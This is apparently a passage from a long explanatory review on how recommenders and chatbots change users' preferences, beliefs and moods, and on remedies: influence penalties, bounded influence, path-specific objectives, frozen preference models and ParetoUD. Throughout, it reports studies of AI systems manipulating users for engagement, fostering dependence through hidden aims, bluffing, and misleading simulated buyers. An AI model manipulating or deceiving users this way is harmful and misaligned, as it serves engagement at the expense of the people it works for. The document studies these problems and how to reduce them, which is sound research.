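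A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The choice model turns that estimate into a probability for each item in the next list, and training adjusts the network until the items users chose get high probabilities. Over many histories, the network learns how preferences tend to change after different lists. Lankireddy and Nair note that some recommenders already model changing tastes to improve their recommendations, but that it remains unclear how those recommendations affect tastes.

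To test a new recommender before release, the developer runs a loop:

1. The network estimates a real user's preferences from their history.
2. The new recommender produces a list.
3. The choice model draws a simulated choice from it.
4. The developer adds the list and the choice to the history and starts again.

Running this loop many times gives a forecast of the user's later preferences, but the forecast misses any change that earlier recommenders have already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer the user's initial preferences from the log, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The penalty needs the third network's estimate because it compares the same user under two recommenders.

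### Measuring the distance from a safe change

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change. They name a few changes that they consider fairly safe and treat any departure from them as suspect. The distance between the user's actual preferences and the safe ones is

D(u, u^safe) = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ^safe ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is their preferences by then, and uₜ^safe is the preferences they would have had after a safe change. E is the average over random outcomes.

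Suppose a feed has given a reader a taste for sensational news. She values a sensational story at 0.9, but without the feed she would have valued it at 0.3, so the story adds 0.6 to D. A sober report that she would value at 0.7 either way adds nothing, although her tastes have changed. A change in her tastes therefore affects D only through the items she picks. D can also be negative, if she would have valued the items more without the change, so it isn't strictly a distance.

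The penalised recommender maximises

Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ ] − ν₁ D(u, u₀) − ν₂ D(u, u^rnd)

The first term is engagement. The reference points are u₀, the user's initial preferences, and u^rnd, the preferences they would have had under a recommender that picks at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set the strength of each penalty. Substituting the formula for D turns each step's score into a weighted average:

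(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜ^rnd

The recommender must therefore find items that suit three versions of the same person. When both weights are 1/3, as in the experiments, the three versions count equally.

Carroll and colleagues call the first reference point very crude. It treats every change as suspect, including growing out of a childish taste, so a recommender trained on it alone would learn to keep people as they were.

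They call changes under the random recommender "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who knew all the available content and chose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use a random recommender, which at least isn't optimized for any goal. But it still exposes people to whatever the site carries, so if most of the catalogue is sensational, the "natural" shifts are those of people shown mostly sensational stories. Users might also abandon a random feed quickly, which would leave few logs to learn from.

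Even with both reference points, the list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty also applies to harmless changes that the list omits. For example, the recommender would be penalized if a man discovered through his video feed that he loves pottery. A separate question is whether changes that happen without a recommender should be trusted.

### Results with simulated users

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it ranges from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Users' preferences start at around 130°. Users expect future lists to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their preferences drift towards ones that such lists would satisfy more easily. They have to pick an item from every list and can't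 leave.

The researchers made users choose more consistently near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, so a recommender earns more engagement from users it can move there. Under the random recommender, most users drift towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender drives them towards 270°, and the myopic one does so less strongly. A user at 130° would value an item at 270° at −0.77, but at 1 after being moved to 270°.

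The myopic recommenders had γ at 0 and the long-horizon ones had it at 0.99. These are average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalties | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
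| Long-horizon, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without penalties, the longer horizon raised engagement, but the score under users' initial preferences fell from 1.99 to −0.08, meaning the items had almost no net value by those preferences. With penalties, that score rose to 6.21.

With the penalties, engagement fell by about 30%, to less than the myopic recommender achieved without them. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that had lengthened the horizon to raise engagement would lose the whole gain. Smaller penalty weights might reduce engagement less but could also fail to work. On the table's figures, if both weights were below about 0.13, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender would score higher on the penalised objective than the penalised one.

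The sum is weak evidence that the penalties helped users, because it adds up the three scores that the penalised recommenders were trained to raise. A high sum shows that the training worked, but the simulation has no separate measure of whether users were better off. The penalised long-horizon recommender scored higher under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28), which suggests that it was partly serving tastes they no longer had.

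### When the developer has to estimate the users

Those results came from training on the true simulated users and scoring with full knowledge of how their preferences change. A real developer would have only logs, so the researchers trained the networks on 7,500 logs of ten steps each, then used the networks both to simulate users for training the recommender and to estimate the scores. The table gives the sum of the three scores for each long-horizon recommender.

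| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalties, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalties, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training with penalties on the learned user model worked almost as well as training on the true users, and both penalised recommenders had far higher estimated scores than the others. But the estimates were too high for the two recommenders that most needed flagging. The worst one had an estimated score of 1.48 under random-recommender preferences, but its true score was −1.83, possibly because a recommender that pushes users to unusual preferences takes them beyond what the logs cover.

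The logs were also unusually useful for estimating how people change under a random feed. Half came from a recommender that chose its lists at random, and half came from one that, 80% of the time, showed the same evenly mixed list as the random baseline. A company's own logs would come mostly from recommenders built to hold attention, so they would provide little evidence about those changes.

The choice model can also be wrong. Suppose a man is offered equal numbers of sensational and sober stories, and picks the sensational ones 75% of the time in January and 90% in March. According to the choice model, β multiplied by the strength of his preference has doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2. Either his preference for sensational stories is now twice as strong, or it is unchanged and he chooses more consistently. A developer who assumes the wrong explanation will either penalise a change in taste that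 didn't happen or fail to penalise one that did.

In the experiments, estimates of preferences were still close to the best possible when β was moderately wrong, but larger errors made them worse. A wrong β also made the network worse at predicting choices. Developers can observe users' choices, so comparing models' predictions with them could help to choose a better model. This comparison can't distinguish between models that predict the same choices, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that choices may be consistent with more than one set of preferences. They tested how wrong choice models affect the preference estimates, but not how they affect penalised training.

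### Bounded influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit instead of a penalty. A penalised system may still change a user if the change earns enough engagement, but under a fixed limit no amount of engagement would justify going further. The proposal, "bounded influence", compares the policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

Here θₜ covers only the user's preferences at time t, and d is some measure of distance. The policy is acceptable only if

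Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

The first condition sets a budget B for cumulative divergence from the baseline. Suppose B is 10 and the system measures divergence weekly. A chatbot that moves someone 0.5 from the baseline and leaves her there uses up the budget in 20 weeks, even though she stopped changing in the first week. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than a temporary one of the same size.

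The second condition is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the gap at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of δ_max in the first week. Both conditions also compare averages. If the averages cover many users, a feed that pushes half of them left and half right could have a divergence of zero.

The baseline depends on the context. In some settings it would be minimal intervention, but for an educational system it might be a human tutor. A pupil's new liking for algebra would then not count as undue influence if a good human tutor would have had the same effect. However, these examples don't provide a procedure for choosing a baseline, and the choice could determine the result. A company that compared its companion chatbot with a rival's might find almost no divergence, even if both made people dependent. The paper also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention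 is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

Bounded influence remains untested. The paper has no experiments and leaves the distance, both limits and the choice of baseline to later work.

### Computing a penalty for a chatbot

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method deals only with preferences, but their 2024 paper restates the idea of natural shifts for cognitive states, which include beliefs and moods. A chatbot developer would have to infer those states from text. No published chatbot appears to have been trained with a penalty for moving users away from where a baseline would have left them, but one could in principle adapt the 2022 distance as follows:

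1. Train a user simulator on real conversations.
2. Start two copies of a simulated user from the same history. One talks to the chatbot in training and the other to a baseline chatbot.
3. After several simulated weeks, have both copies rate the replies that the first copy received.
4. Subtract a penalty in proportion to the gap between their ratings.

In the toy retention example, the shopkeeper came to prefer evenings with her chatbot to evenings with her friends. After that change, she might rate an evening's chat at 0.9. If she had talked to a plain bookkeeping assistant instead, she might rate it at 0.3, so the penalty would be based on a gap of 0.6. The baseline can't be a chatbot that chooses its replies at random, because it could barely hold a conversation.

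For the first step, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that generate a hidden state before writing each message. Earlier work found that this makes them more robust when they interact with assistants unlike those in their training data. This robustness matters for a penalty because the chatbot in training will differ from the ones in the logs.

Inferring real people's states is harder. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as one that AI can provide emotional support. Four language models then predicted the second rating from the transcript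 and the first rating.

The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, with typical errors of 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been about as accurate as the weaker models. Adding people's personality scores and backgrounds didn't reliably improve the predictions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

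A developer couldn't avoid the problem by penalising manipulative language instead. Shen and colleagues tried nine measures from existing tools for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and eight were essentially unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The study measured beliefs immediately after one conversation, but dependence can take months to develop. *BeliefShift* (2026) tests whether language models can track a user's changing beliefs over 10 to 50 sessions, but the sessions are simulated.

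Real people can also supply a baseline. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts.

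The average changes after the policy conversations tended to resemble those in the polls, and the control group's did not. But only the polls brought people's opinions closer together. Comparing averages misses this difference, because two processes can move the average the same way while one leaves people further apart. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training chatbots to match the polls, because a chatbot could produce the same changes by quite different means.

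The closest published training method uses the truth as its reference point. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a seller who persuades a simulated buyer to view a house. Another language model inferred the buyer's beliefs from the conversation, and the seller lost reward if those beliefs ended up further from the facts. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer initially gives a 50% chance that it has one. Raising that to 90% counts as 0.4 of harm and lowering it to 10% counts as 0.4 of benefit, whereas a penalty on the size of the change would treat the two alike.

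On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained seller scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of a similar model. Its task reward was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced the score for misleading only to 0.25 but kept the task reward at 0.52. This approach works for garages because there is a fact to compare with, but no fact determines how attached the shopkeeper should be to her chatbot.

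For moods, developers already do much of the necessary measurement, but they use it to reward change. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user's mood gets a score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the final score becomes the chatbot's reward. *EmoLLM* (2026) rewards the improvement in predicted mood from the start of a conversation to the end. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply by

½ × (fall in negative emotion)/100 + ½ × (rise in relational state)/100

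where a higher relational state means that the user is more willing to engage. A reply that lowers distress from 80 to 60 and raises the relational state from 40 to 50 earns 0.15. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) proposes balancing emotional goals with cognitive ones, but this too rewards changes in the user's state.

These chatbots are meant to cheer up upset people, so a penalty measured from the user's initial mood would discourage the intended effect. As in the tutor example, the baseline could instead be the mood a good human counsellor would leave the same person in, and the penalty would apply only to differences from that mood.

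Under any such penalty, the chatbot can also raise its score by misleading the model that estimates the user's state. If that model relies on what users write, training will favour influence that doesn't appear in their messages. For example, the shopkeeper might keep writing that she can do her own accounts, but still bring them to the chatbot every evening.

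## Rewarding only the effects that do not pass through the user's mind

A penalty lowers a system's reward when it changes people. A developer could instead leave the change out of the calculation, so that the system neither gains nor loses by it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose rewarding an action for its effects except those that pass through certain protected parts of the world, such as a user's preferences. The horizon can stay long because the objective withholds credit only for those effects, whereas MONA gives an action no credit for any later outcome.

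### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world's state "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and open to manipulation, and they call the rest "robust." A person's political beliefs are delicate because a developer can't write down which beliefs users ought to hold, and a system that deliberately tried to change those beliefs could easily do harm.

A reward can be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no defensible way to rank the possible states, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. The law may forbid the reward, for example if a trading program would gain by moving a market price. Designers may also want to separate roles, as when a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

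Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough, because opinions still affect a reward for clicks that never mentions them.

### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

The objective compares each possible action a with a default action ā, such as doing nothing. Let Z be the delicate state over time, and Z_ā the course it would have taken after the default action. Let π be the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards, and U the total reward. The score is

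score(a) = E[ U(a, π, Z_ā) ]

This score is the expected total reward if the system takes action a and then follows π, while the delicate state develops as if the system had taken the default action. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this score minus the default action's score, but the default action's score is the same for every a, so subtracting it doesn't change which action the system chooses.

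To apply the formula to the woman with the tax form, suppose her confidence is the only delicate state and affects only how often she returns. As before, the numbers are invented, and the developer scores each reply as her rating plus one point for each later visit that week.

| Reply | Rating | Actual visits | Ordinary total | Visits if her confidence had followed the default | Path-specific total |
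|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the form | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Unsettles her | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The unsettling reply loses credit for the visits that her self-doubt would cause, but the explanation still gets credit for the visit that its usefulness led to, without an overseer having to forecast that visit.

The method removes the arrows in the causal influence diagram that run to the delicate state from the system's actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state matter because a reply could also shake her confidence indirectly, by causing her to miss the deadline. With both sets removed, no path runs from the action through her confidence to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on her confidence.

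The method also avoids the obstacle that Evans and Kasirzadeh found in fixes for reward tampering. It lets a user's opinions affect the next click, but predicts that click from the opinions the user would have had by default.

### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river, and their position is the delicate state.

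| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person stayed on the path. On that assumption, pushing gains nothing and the short way remains blocked, so the agent takes the long way, for a total of 1.

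A designer could get the same behaviour here by subtracting 11 points for a push, which would leave the standard agent with −1. This works because the example is simple, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write.

Now suppose the agent has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. Sometimes it pushes the person into the river by accident. It then scores its options with the person already in the river, so it takes the short way for a reward of 10. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would do worse on both measures, because the harm has already happened. But the objective would give the agent no reason to pull the person out, even if it could.

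### Three aims that are easily confused

A system may have no reason to change the user, may try not to change them, or may try to keep them from changing. These systems can behave differently. Suppose a recommender could give a reader a taste for pottery, or a friend could do so first.

| The system's aim | If its own videos would change her tastes | If a friend has changed her tastes |
|---|---|---|
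| Have no reason to change her | Ignores the change when choosing videos | Shows her pottery |
| Try not to change her | Gives up some clicks to avoid the change | Shows her pottery, if this would not change her further |
| Keep her constant | Gives up some clicks to avoid the change | Tries to restore her old tastes |

A path-specific objective serves the first aim. The penalties for departing from a baseline serve the second, and a penalty for any departure from the user's initial preferences comes close to serving the third.

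Farquhar and colleagues describe their system as one that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state. They use an earlier definition of intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also explains. Under this definition, an agent intends to influence something if it would be willing to choose a different policy when the same effect was guaranteed to happen anyway. The standard agent at the river meets this definition, because it would have no need to push someone who was about to fall in. A system can still change a user without intending to.

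### Estimating the default

To calculate the score, a developer has to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. There are three options:

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a policy the developer trusts. For the shopkeeper who lost faith in her arithmetic, this might be a plain bookkeeping assistant.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the state usually changes, for instance that her confidence grows slightly each month with practice.
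- A fixed state assumes that she stays as she is now. This works if the developer can record her present state and expects it to change little.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the first option the most principled and the other two useful shortcuts. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the system will again have an incentive to change the user. If the estimate is the state that the system's own policy would produce, the result is the ordinary objective.

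Experiments can't generally reveal the true path-specific effect more than one step ahead. Suppose a reply leads the woman to file her form. Filing earns reward directly, but it also raises her confidence, which affects later visits. The objective has to combine the reward from the filed form with the confidence she would have had after the default reply, when she might not have filed. No real user experiences both outcomes, and randomly assigning replies to different users doesn't solve this, because the effect depends on how the two outcomes are related within the same person.

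A developer can calculate the effect by making further assumptions, such as that chance affects the two histories independently. A simulator can be designed to satisfy those assumptions, but they may not hold for people. A poor estimate may make the system worse at its job, but it still removes the incentive to control the delicate state as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action.

### The frozen preference model

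In a special case of the fixed state, the developer learns a model of a person's preferences, freezes it and uses it to reward the system. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for a recommender in 2021. The recommender is rewarded for the clicks the model predicts from the original user instead of the clicks it actually gets, so it is still rewarded for showing her things she likes.

A comment by the researcher Koen Holtman on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a case where this method helps. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and a user who doesn't click leaves. She clicks on a cat post 50% of the time and on a first panda post 40% of the time, but once she has read one panda post, she clicks on every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring 0.97. If the posts are scored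 as though her opinions never changed, the panda posts score only 0.66, so the recommender shows her cats.

The model has to predict what the user would click if earlier recommendations had not influenced them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, suggest training it on data in which each user saw only one post. Holtman objects that this would leave very little usable data and could make the recommendations much worse.

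Freezing the user also hides the harm of changing her for the worse. In the earlier clickbait example, a frozen model of the trusting reader predicts 80 points from ten items of clickbait and 50 from ten items of news. The clickbait actually earns 8 points, all from the first item, because that item leaves the reader disillusioned. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that scoring everything by the reader's initial state makes constant clickbait the best policy in their version, although an ordinary long-horizon recommender would avoid it. The choice to treat trust as delicate or not can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

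### The news site again

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news site from the 2020 experiments on hidden incentives. They treated readers' interests as delicate and readers' loyalty as robust, because they thought it wrong to try to influence interests but fine to earn loyalty through good service.

The recommenders' ordinary training was already short-sighted, so the researchers changed the outer loop. It now compared the recommenders by how well they would have done if readers' interests had followed the default. The researchers tried all three kinds of estimate. One used readers' initial interests, one used the interests readers would have developed under random recommendations, and one assumed that each reader's favourite topic became slightly more appealing at every step. They ran each version for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds.

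All three versions reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection, though the random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary selection and, as intended, loyalty changed just as much. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

Context swapping, the remedy from 2020, seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, and recommenders that predict badly cause less drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and readers' interests ended up drifting more. Swapping also leaves some of the incentive to change readers in place, because recommenders return to groups they have already influenced.

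Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender adds to this by showing them the same topics more often. Removing the incentive therefore slowed the drift without stopping it. The experiment can't show whether the readers were better off, because it included no measure of which interests would be good for them.

### When side effects are harmless

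Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if unmotivated side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. A path-specific objective stops the system from looking for the right spots, but this makes the system safe only if the state is stable. The readers' interests in the simulation are not stable, so the objective does not make that system safe.

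They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and others push them in many directions. This hypothesis seems less plausible for someone who talks to one chatbot every evening and hears little else. Beliefs could be unstable even when a reader's feed contains many competing views. If the articles he finds most interesting today also happen to radicalise him, a system with no incentive to radicalise him will show him those articles anyway. A penalty on induced change would at least discourage the system from showing them. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though an example can prove that one is unstable.

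Armstrong and Gorman describe a related failure, in which the system behaves as if it were still trying to manipulate people. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents. If the opponent carries a flashy, expensive mace, the player comes to overrate maces and also learns to use one. If the opponent carries a sword, the player learns about swords and buys the cheaper sword. The designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

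In the data, however, the changed ranking and the knowledge of maces always appear together, so the system can attribute the purchases to either one. The method works if the system attributes them to the ranking. If it attributes them to the knowledge instead, it still predicts that the mace will sell and keeps promoting it. The incentive test's developers replied that they had added "instrumental" to the name "control incentive" to distinguish it from influence as a side effect.

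### A chatbot whose job is to inform

A chatbot often helps by changing what someone believes. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have educational assistants and therapy chatbots. If the user's beliefs are delicate, a path-specific objective does not reward that help.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, show both sides of this in two small games. In the first, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. An opponent, who can't see which, attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak defender therefore gets 2 points if it bluffs by defending and 1 if it retreats, so ordinary training teaches it to bluff. The path-specific version ignores any effect on the opponent's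 decision, which leaves a weak defender only the point for retreating, so it learns to retreat.

In the second game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to a second player, who has to guess the number. The first player earns points when the guess is right, but 10% of the time it can earn more by causing a particular wrong guess. It can earn reward only by influencing the second player's decision. If effects through that decision are not rewarded, every signal scores the same, so the first player learns nothing and its signals neither deceive nor inform the second.

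Sahbane and colleagues also tried "shielding", which checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. Shielding produced honest play in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

A chatbot developer could limit the damage by treating parts of the user's mind differently. The woman's understanding of the tax form could count as robust, so the chatbot would be rewarded for a clear explanation when the tax office accepts the form. Her confidence and her attachment to the chatbot would count as delicate. But one reply often changes all three. A model of the user might then attribute her extra visits to what she learned about tax when they came from self-doubt, just as the game could attribute purchases to knowledge of maces. The division works better when the chatbot acts for her,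 for example by filing the form itself, because much of that benefit doesn't depend on changing what she thinks or feels.

### Related work on language models

No developer appears to have trained a language model with a path-specific objective that protects its users' beliefs or moods. Recent work on reward models uses a similar idea for a different purpose, to keep irrelevant features of a reply from affecting its predicted reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to do this for features such as length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation of a reply into two parts, predicts the reward from one and trains the other to carry no information about the reward. Neither method accounts for the reply's effect on the user, so a reply that seemed relevant could still score well even if it unsettled the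 user.

Experiments with people could help estimate the default. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares how a language model and a static flip card change people's beliefs. The people who saw the card show how beliefs change on average without a conversation. A path-specific score would need an estimate of how the beliefs of the same person who talked to the chatbot would have changed without the conversation, over a much longer period than one experiment.

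The closest parallel is *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), which protects the model's beliefs instead of the user's. It aims to make a model's answers respond to evidence but not to pressure from a confident user. Without further training, the method adjusts the model's answer using what the model would report in the same context with the pressure neutralised. In the paper's benchmark, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or as pressure depending on how reliable the source is said to be, and the researchers know how far a rational answer should move.

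The same distinction applies to chatbots. An objective that gave credit for changing users' beliefs through evidence, but not through pressure, would let a chatbot teach without rewarding it for manipulation. To use such an objective, the developer would have to tell the two apart in a real person's mind, with no right answer set in advance.

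## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

People go to tutors and therapists in order to change, so a developer can't make an AI tutor safe by ruling out every change in its users. Each remedy so far depends on a view about which changes are acceptable. MONA's overseer has to decide which later effects deserve approval, a penalty needs a baseline, and a path-specific objective needs a list of states to protect. Even myopic training favors some changes over others, since it doesn't reward slow learning. The user is the obvious person to decide which changes are acceptable, but users can disagree with their own past and future selves.

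### When no policy suits every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues give this disagreement a precise form. They take one user state θ and let that version of the person score every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state:

V(π; θ) = E [ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) ]

The policy π with the highest V is best by that version's preferences. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the preferences of every version the person could become.

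Bob's situation is ambiguous because the natural Bob and the converted Bob prefer different systems. Over three steps, the natural Bob gives 30 points to a system that does nothing and −300 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −300 to the first and 300 to the second. The earlier example is unambiguous because the person scored inaction higher in both states. But the real-time objective, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, still favours influence in that example.

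Resolving an ambiguous case requires deciding whether the earlier or the later self's scores count. Bob and Diana, the woman with the AI personal trainer, have identical scores, so any rule based only on scores will treat them alike. Anyone who sides with the earlier Bob but the later Diana will therefore disagree with such a rule about one of them.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

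| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Reason for choosing it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | They are the one living through that step | It rewards moving people into states where they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It rewards any change that leaves them approving, even over a single step |
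| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system can't gain by changing the judge | It can lock people in, or push them towards a self who is unhappy |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | It leaves room for growth | It can't credit improvements on that course, and can still push people off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave their development as it would have been | It rules out influence | It often permits little besides inaction |
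| Myopic reward | The present person, for the next step only | The system can't plan for later gains | It still rewards immediate influence and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose, such as a better-informed one | Some versions may judge better than others | The designers may choose badly, and the system can still push people away from that version |
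| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No version does worse than it would without the system | Inaction may be the only policy left |

Developers can end up with one of these objectives without choosing it. For example, if a developer learns a user's wishes once and then trains a chatbot on long simulated conversations to satisfy them, the resulting objective is close to initial reward.

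### Locking a person in

Initial reward can make it optimal to influence Bob, even though the preferences used to judge outcomes never change. If he starts in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his wishes, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues use the term "lock-in" for keeping a user in a state they would otherwise have left.

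Asking the user again every month might not help, because once the system has entrenched his preference for conspiracy content, he would sincerely repeat that he wants more of it. A therapy chatbot could likewise entrench unhealthy patterns of thought in someone who endorses them at first but would otherwise have come to question them.

Lock-in can also stop harmless discoveries. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a human player in a cooking game. The player at first likes only delivering finished dishes but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. At one point the player is near the onions and could easily put one in a pot, which would raise the team's score. A robot trained on the player's initial preferences would block the way, because a player who enjoyed handling onions would deliver fewer dishes.

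### The would-be poet

The same objective can also lead a system to turn a person into someone who hates the result. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. If the ambitious Derek scores every step, the best policy is to get him writing and keep him at it. Once he lives as a poet he dislikes it and would score each step −10, but those scores don't count, so the assistant keeps encouraging him. The system gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of living the life he wanted.

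A second, deliberately artificial example has clearer numbers. A man called Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always falls one unit short of his target. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. By his original preferences, this result scores 0, up from −1, but by his new preferences it scores −5, because he worries more and still misses his target.

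The example of Derek is based on Parfit's own case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find that hard to believe. This supports ending the encouragement once Derek's ambition has gone. But Parfit's case differs from Derek's because no one had pushed him into poetry, and he had not tried the life and hated it, so it is little help in deciding whether the assistant should have started encouraging Derek.

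One repair is to recalculate at every step, scoring the future by what the person wants at that step. The assistant would still talk Derek into becoming a poet, but would stop once he disliked it. This doesn't help Bob, who wants more of the same once he has been converted. Another repair is to score the future by what the person would have wanted without the assistant, but that would not protect Derek, because he would have kept his ambition.

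### Influence that no version would refuse

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between versions. It calls a policy π "unambiguously desirable" if

V(π; θ) ≥ V(inaction; θ) for every θ the person could reach

Inaction always passes this test. To rule it out when a better policy passes, ParetoUD also requires that no other passing policy be better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest.

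ParetoUD can permit an AI system to influence a person even when their possible future selves would disagree. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system could talk Taylor into either career. The cook that Taylor might become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, so their preferences don't settle which career is better. But both of them, and the present Taylor, think that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to encourage either career. It doesn't specify which, so a developer could let a cookery school pay to have the system encourage cooking and still satisfy the rule.

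With Bob, only inaction passes. A single conspiracy theory in three steps would lower the natural Bob's total from 30 to −80, and the converted Bob's enthusiasm can't offset that because each version has a veto. Diana's tired self likewise vetoes every nudge. Leaving aside privileged reward, whose result depends on which version the designers pick, only ParetoUD and the constrained objective leave both Bob and Derek alone. Both also leave Diana on her couch.

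The more versions of themselves a person could become, the more likely at least one of them is to object. A tutor would break the rule by teaching algebra if any version of the pupil, however unlikely, would rather never have learned it. *Constructive Alignment* argues that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that an account of alignment needs some way to say which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if it leaves a system nothing to do, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

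ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Every version of Charlie, whatever his target, would rather he drank two units of water than one, so the rule lets the assistant frighten him into drinking two. His anxiety doesn't count against the policy, because each version compares amounts of water while taking its own level of worry as given. The comparison leaves out whether any version would rather be calm or anxious.

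### Four answers and the best case for each

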